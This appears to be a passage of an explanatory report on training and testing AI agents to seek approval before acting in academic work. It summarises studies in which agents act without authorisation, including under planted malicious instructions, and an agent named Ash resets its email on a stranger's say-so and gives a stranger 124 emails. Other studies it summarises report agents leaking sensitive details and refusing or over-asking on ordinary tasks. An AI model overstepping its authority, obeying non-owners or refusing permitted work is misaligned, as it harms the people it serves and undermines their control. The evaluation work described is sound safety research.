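An agent trained to hold back may later be trained only to be helpful. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether gains in safety last through this later training. One language model acted as the agent, another simulated the results of its actions, and another scored it for safety and helpfulness. After the later training, 84% of the safety gains remained. This is encouraging, but the scores measured safety in general, not whether the agent asked before acting.

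### Estimating whether the scholar would approve

The agent also needs to estimate p well. Its estimates are calibrated if people approve about 90% of the actions to which it gives a 90% chance of approval. In a simulation, the developer knows what the user would have said, so the developer can have the agent state its estimate before each action and deduct points when it is wrong.

The choice of scoring rule affects how heavily training penalizes overconfidence. A common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the agent's estimate of the chance of approval and the outcome, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. If users approve 90% of some kind of action, an agent that estimates 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.090, and one that estimates 0.999 has 0.0998. That difference is tiny for an error that would let the agent send the request for raw data without asking. A logarithmic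 score takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened. The average penalties are then 0.33 and 0.69, so the overconfident agent's penalty is about twice as large. The logarithmic score therefore seems better for training agents on actions that are rarely unwanted but hard to undo.

Approvals from real users can be misleading training data. In Yan's experiment, people who had written their own permission rules still let 148 overreaching actions go ahead, 133 of which they had personally approved. A model trained on those approvals would learn that people like it when agents overreach. It would be better to show people the completed action later, when they have time to read it, and ask whether they had wanted it.

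Even careful people disagree. Pochampally's three students were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. If two of three colleagues would be happy for an agent to send a message, a good estimate of the chance that a given colleague would approve is nearer two thirds than one. A laboratory can improve on that estimate only by telling the agent which colleague it works for.

### How often agents ask

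Pochampally first showed each model a proposed action and asked what it should do. He then gave the models 48 of the same scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and the option of asking the user a question. Every model asked less often when it had to act. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the share fell from 40.0% to 6.7%. The cause of the drop is unclear because the tasks also differed from the judgements in other ways, such as never mentioning permission. Still, the results suggest that a scholar learns little about what an agent will do by asking it whether it would check with her before emailing a journal.

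The models also make different mistakes when they judge a proposed action:

| Model | Would act when most of the students would not | Would hold back when most of the students would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |

Models were 17 to 63 percentage points less willing to act if an action was irreversible, but whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to most of them. In the graded list of academic actions, a message that leaves the group needs sign-off largely because outsiders will see it. Pochampally based each feature on only three kinds of situation, but if the result holds up, scholars can't expect current models to ask first for that reason unless told to.

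Models do much better with explicit rules. The three models that Pochampally tested with a written policy made the right choice at least 97% of the time. A laboratory could therefore gain a lot from a written rule such as "never submit a paper until every author has approved the final version", as long as the rule stays in the context window.

To test agents in longer tasks, Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, expanded them into 286 tasks, and ran four models on them in 6,864 sessions. Agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of the sessions, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the set-up. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed the overall rate. Ordinary pressures in the task led to more overreach (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in it (17.6%), perhaps because developers have trained their models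 more to resist attacks.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of sessions, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't prove that asking kept agents within their authority, because they may ask more in tasks where the limits are easier to see, and the researchers could adjust only for factors such as the model and subject area. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its sessions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%.

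Providers could publish such figures in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Askell and Carlsmith say Anthropic will use its system cards to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution. The most useful figures for scholars would be how often the agent acts without authority and how often it asks needlessly, both measured while it uses tools. A single confirmation rate would be less useful because an agent can raise it by asking about everything.

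### Asking the wrong person

An agent can ask first and still make a mistake, as one case in *Agents of Chaos* shows. The researchers set up six OpenClaw agents with email accounts, chat and file storage. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents normally or tried to make them fail. Each agent had an owner, but other people could write to it.

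One of these other people asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for that, so it proposed resetting its whole email set-up instead. It asked for confirmation, received it, checked again and went ahead. But the person who confirmed was not Ash's owner, and the owner then had to reinstall everything. The reset also left the email on the provider's server.

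Like the other agents, Ash often obeyed people who did not own it. It gave one non-owner records of 124 emails, most unrelated to that person. Training therefore has to include sessions in which someone approves an action without the authority to do so. For a scholar's agent, that could be a co-author who approves a submission on everyone's behalf, or a student who approves an email that will go out in her professor's name.

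The agents asked their owners too many questions about their own tasks and too few about strangers' requests. They rarely worked alone for long and kept asking for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. According to Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test*, they did resist attempts to tamper with data and rejected some people who pretended to be their owners. The study looked for weaknesses in an early system. It is good evidence that such failures happen, but it does not estimate how often, so it can't support a claim that six agents out of ten will obey a stranger.

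### Permission to send, and what to leave out

A scholar who has approved an email to a colleague may not have approved everything the agent puts in it. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the workplace test in which every model leaked sensitive information, also measured how much useful information the agents passed on. Normally four pieces of information belonged in the message and four were unsuitable for its recipient.

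The models that conveyed more of the information the recipient needed also tended to leak more of what they should have withheld. DeepSeek-R1 leaked least often, in 15.8% of cases, but conveyed only 53% of the needed information. GPT-5 leaked in 27.8% of cases and conveyed 93%. Grok-3 leaked most often, in 50.9% of cases, and conveyed 95%.

Agents leaked more to superiors than to junior staff, and generally more to colleagues than to outsiders. If research agents behave similarly, Tom's agent might be careful with a stranger but include a participant's diagnosis, or Ana's complaint about the schedule, in its weekly summary for Ruiz. The graded list lets the agent send routine messages within the laboratory without sign-off unless they contain participants' data or a promise. The agent would therefore have to notice the diagnosis to know that it should ask first, and it could send the complaint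 without asking.

Several of these models are now old, but a later test does not suggest that the problem has gone away. *Capable but Careless* (2026) gave fifteen agents everyday personal tasks, and twelve disclosed something they shouldn't have in more than half of the scenarios. GPT-5.4 did so in only 18.8%, partly because it refused 41.9% of the tasks. Among the tasks it attempted, the figure was 32.4%. A grader who counts only leaks would reward an agent for refusing to write the email, so the score has to include what the user loses when the agent is too cautious, as it does with needless questions.

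### Trained judgement and fixed checks

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement to rules, because no list of rules anticipates every situation and a rule applied rigidly can defeat its own purpose. They also worry about what else a model learns from a narrow rule. If it has to recommend professional help even when that does the user no good, it may come to care more about protecting itself from blame than about helping. An agent punished during training for every unauthorised act might develop a similar habit. It could send long requests for approval that list every conceivable risk, so that the user has agreed to whatever happens.

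But Anthropic also says that firm rules make sense when errors are very costly, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. Publishing restricted data meets all three conditions, and submitting a paper meets them to a lesser extent. By this reasoning, a scholar should have a fixed check for such actions, however good the model's judgement is. She loses little by it, because she submits only a few papers a year.

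For ordinary correspondence, there is a stronger case for training the agent to ask first than for using a fixed check. A fixed check treats a thank-you note and a promise of co-authorship as the same action, "send email". If it stops both, the scholar soon approves emails without reading them, but if it stops neither, the agent sends the promise without approval. Telling the two apart requires a model that can interpret the text, either the agent itself or a second model that reviews its actions.

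The two methods also support each other. A well-trained agent asks fewer trivial questions and includes the relevant facts in the important ones, so the person checking is more likely to catch a mistake. If an agent stopped by itself in 95% of the cases where it should, and the person caught 60% of the rest, only 2% of the unauthorised actions would get through. The real figure would probably be higher, because the agent and the person tend to miss the same problems. For example, if nobody has put the data agreement in the folder, the upload looks fine to both the agent and Tom.

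Scholars can't retrain a commercial model, but they can choose what they connect it to and which actions they must click to approve. After Yue's experience, relying only on the prompt to enforce the most important rule would be unwise.

### What is untested in academic work

Tests of whether agents ask before acting mostly involve office work, software and personal errands. Education is one of the ten areas covered by Zhang and colleagues' tasks, but none of these studies set out to test cases involving a paper with three authors, a data use agreement or a university's signing official. In most of their scenarios, the user can approve whatever the agent proposes. Many academic decisions also need someone else's approval, and an agent that is good at asking its user might never ask that other person.

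The tasks are also short. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents five minutes, but an agent may work on a paper for a day. Yue's instruction worked on a small inbox but was lost when the agent worked on a large one, so a good result in a short test is weak evidence of what an agent will do after ten hours and several compactions.

It is also unclear whose judgement an academic agent should learn. The labels in DelegationBench come from three computer-science students. A historian, a clinical researcher and a particle physicist may disagree about whether an agent can circulate a draft or ask another group for its data, and customs within a department can differ almost as much.

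A university could build its own simulated laboratory to test an agent it plans to license. The simulation would need invented participants, a restricted dataset, a co-author who has not seen the paper and a grant form that only one person may sign. Staff could run the agent through each situation a hundred times, including some very long sessions, and count both the unauthorised acts and the needless questions. A hundred runs without an unauthorised act would be reassuring for emails but less so for genomes, since an agent that publishes restricted data 3% of the time still has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing a hundred runs without doing so.
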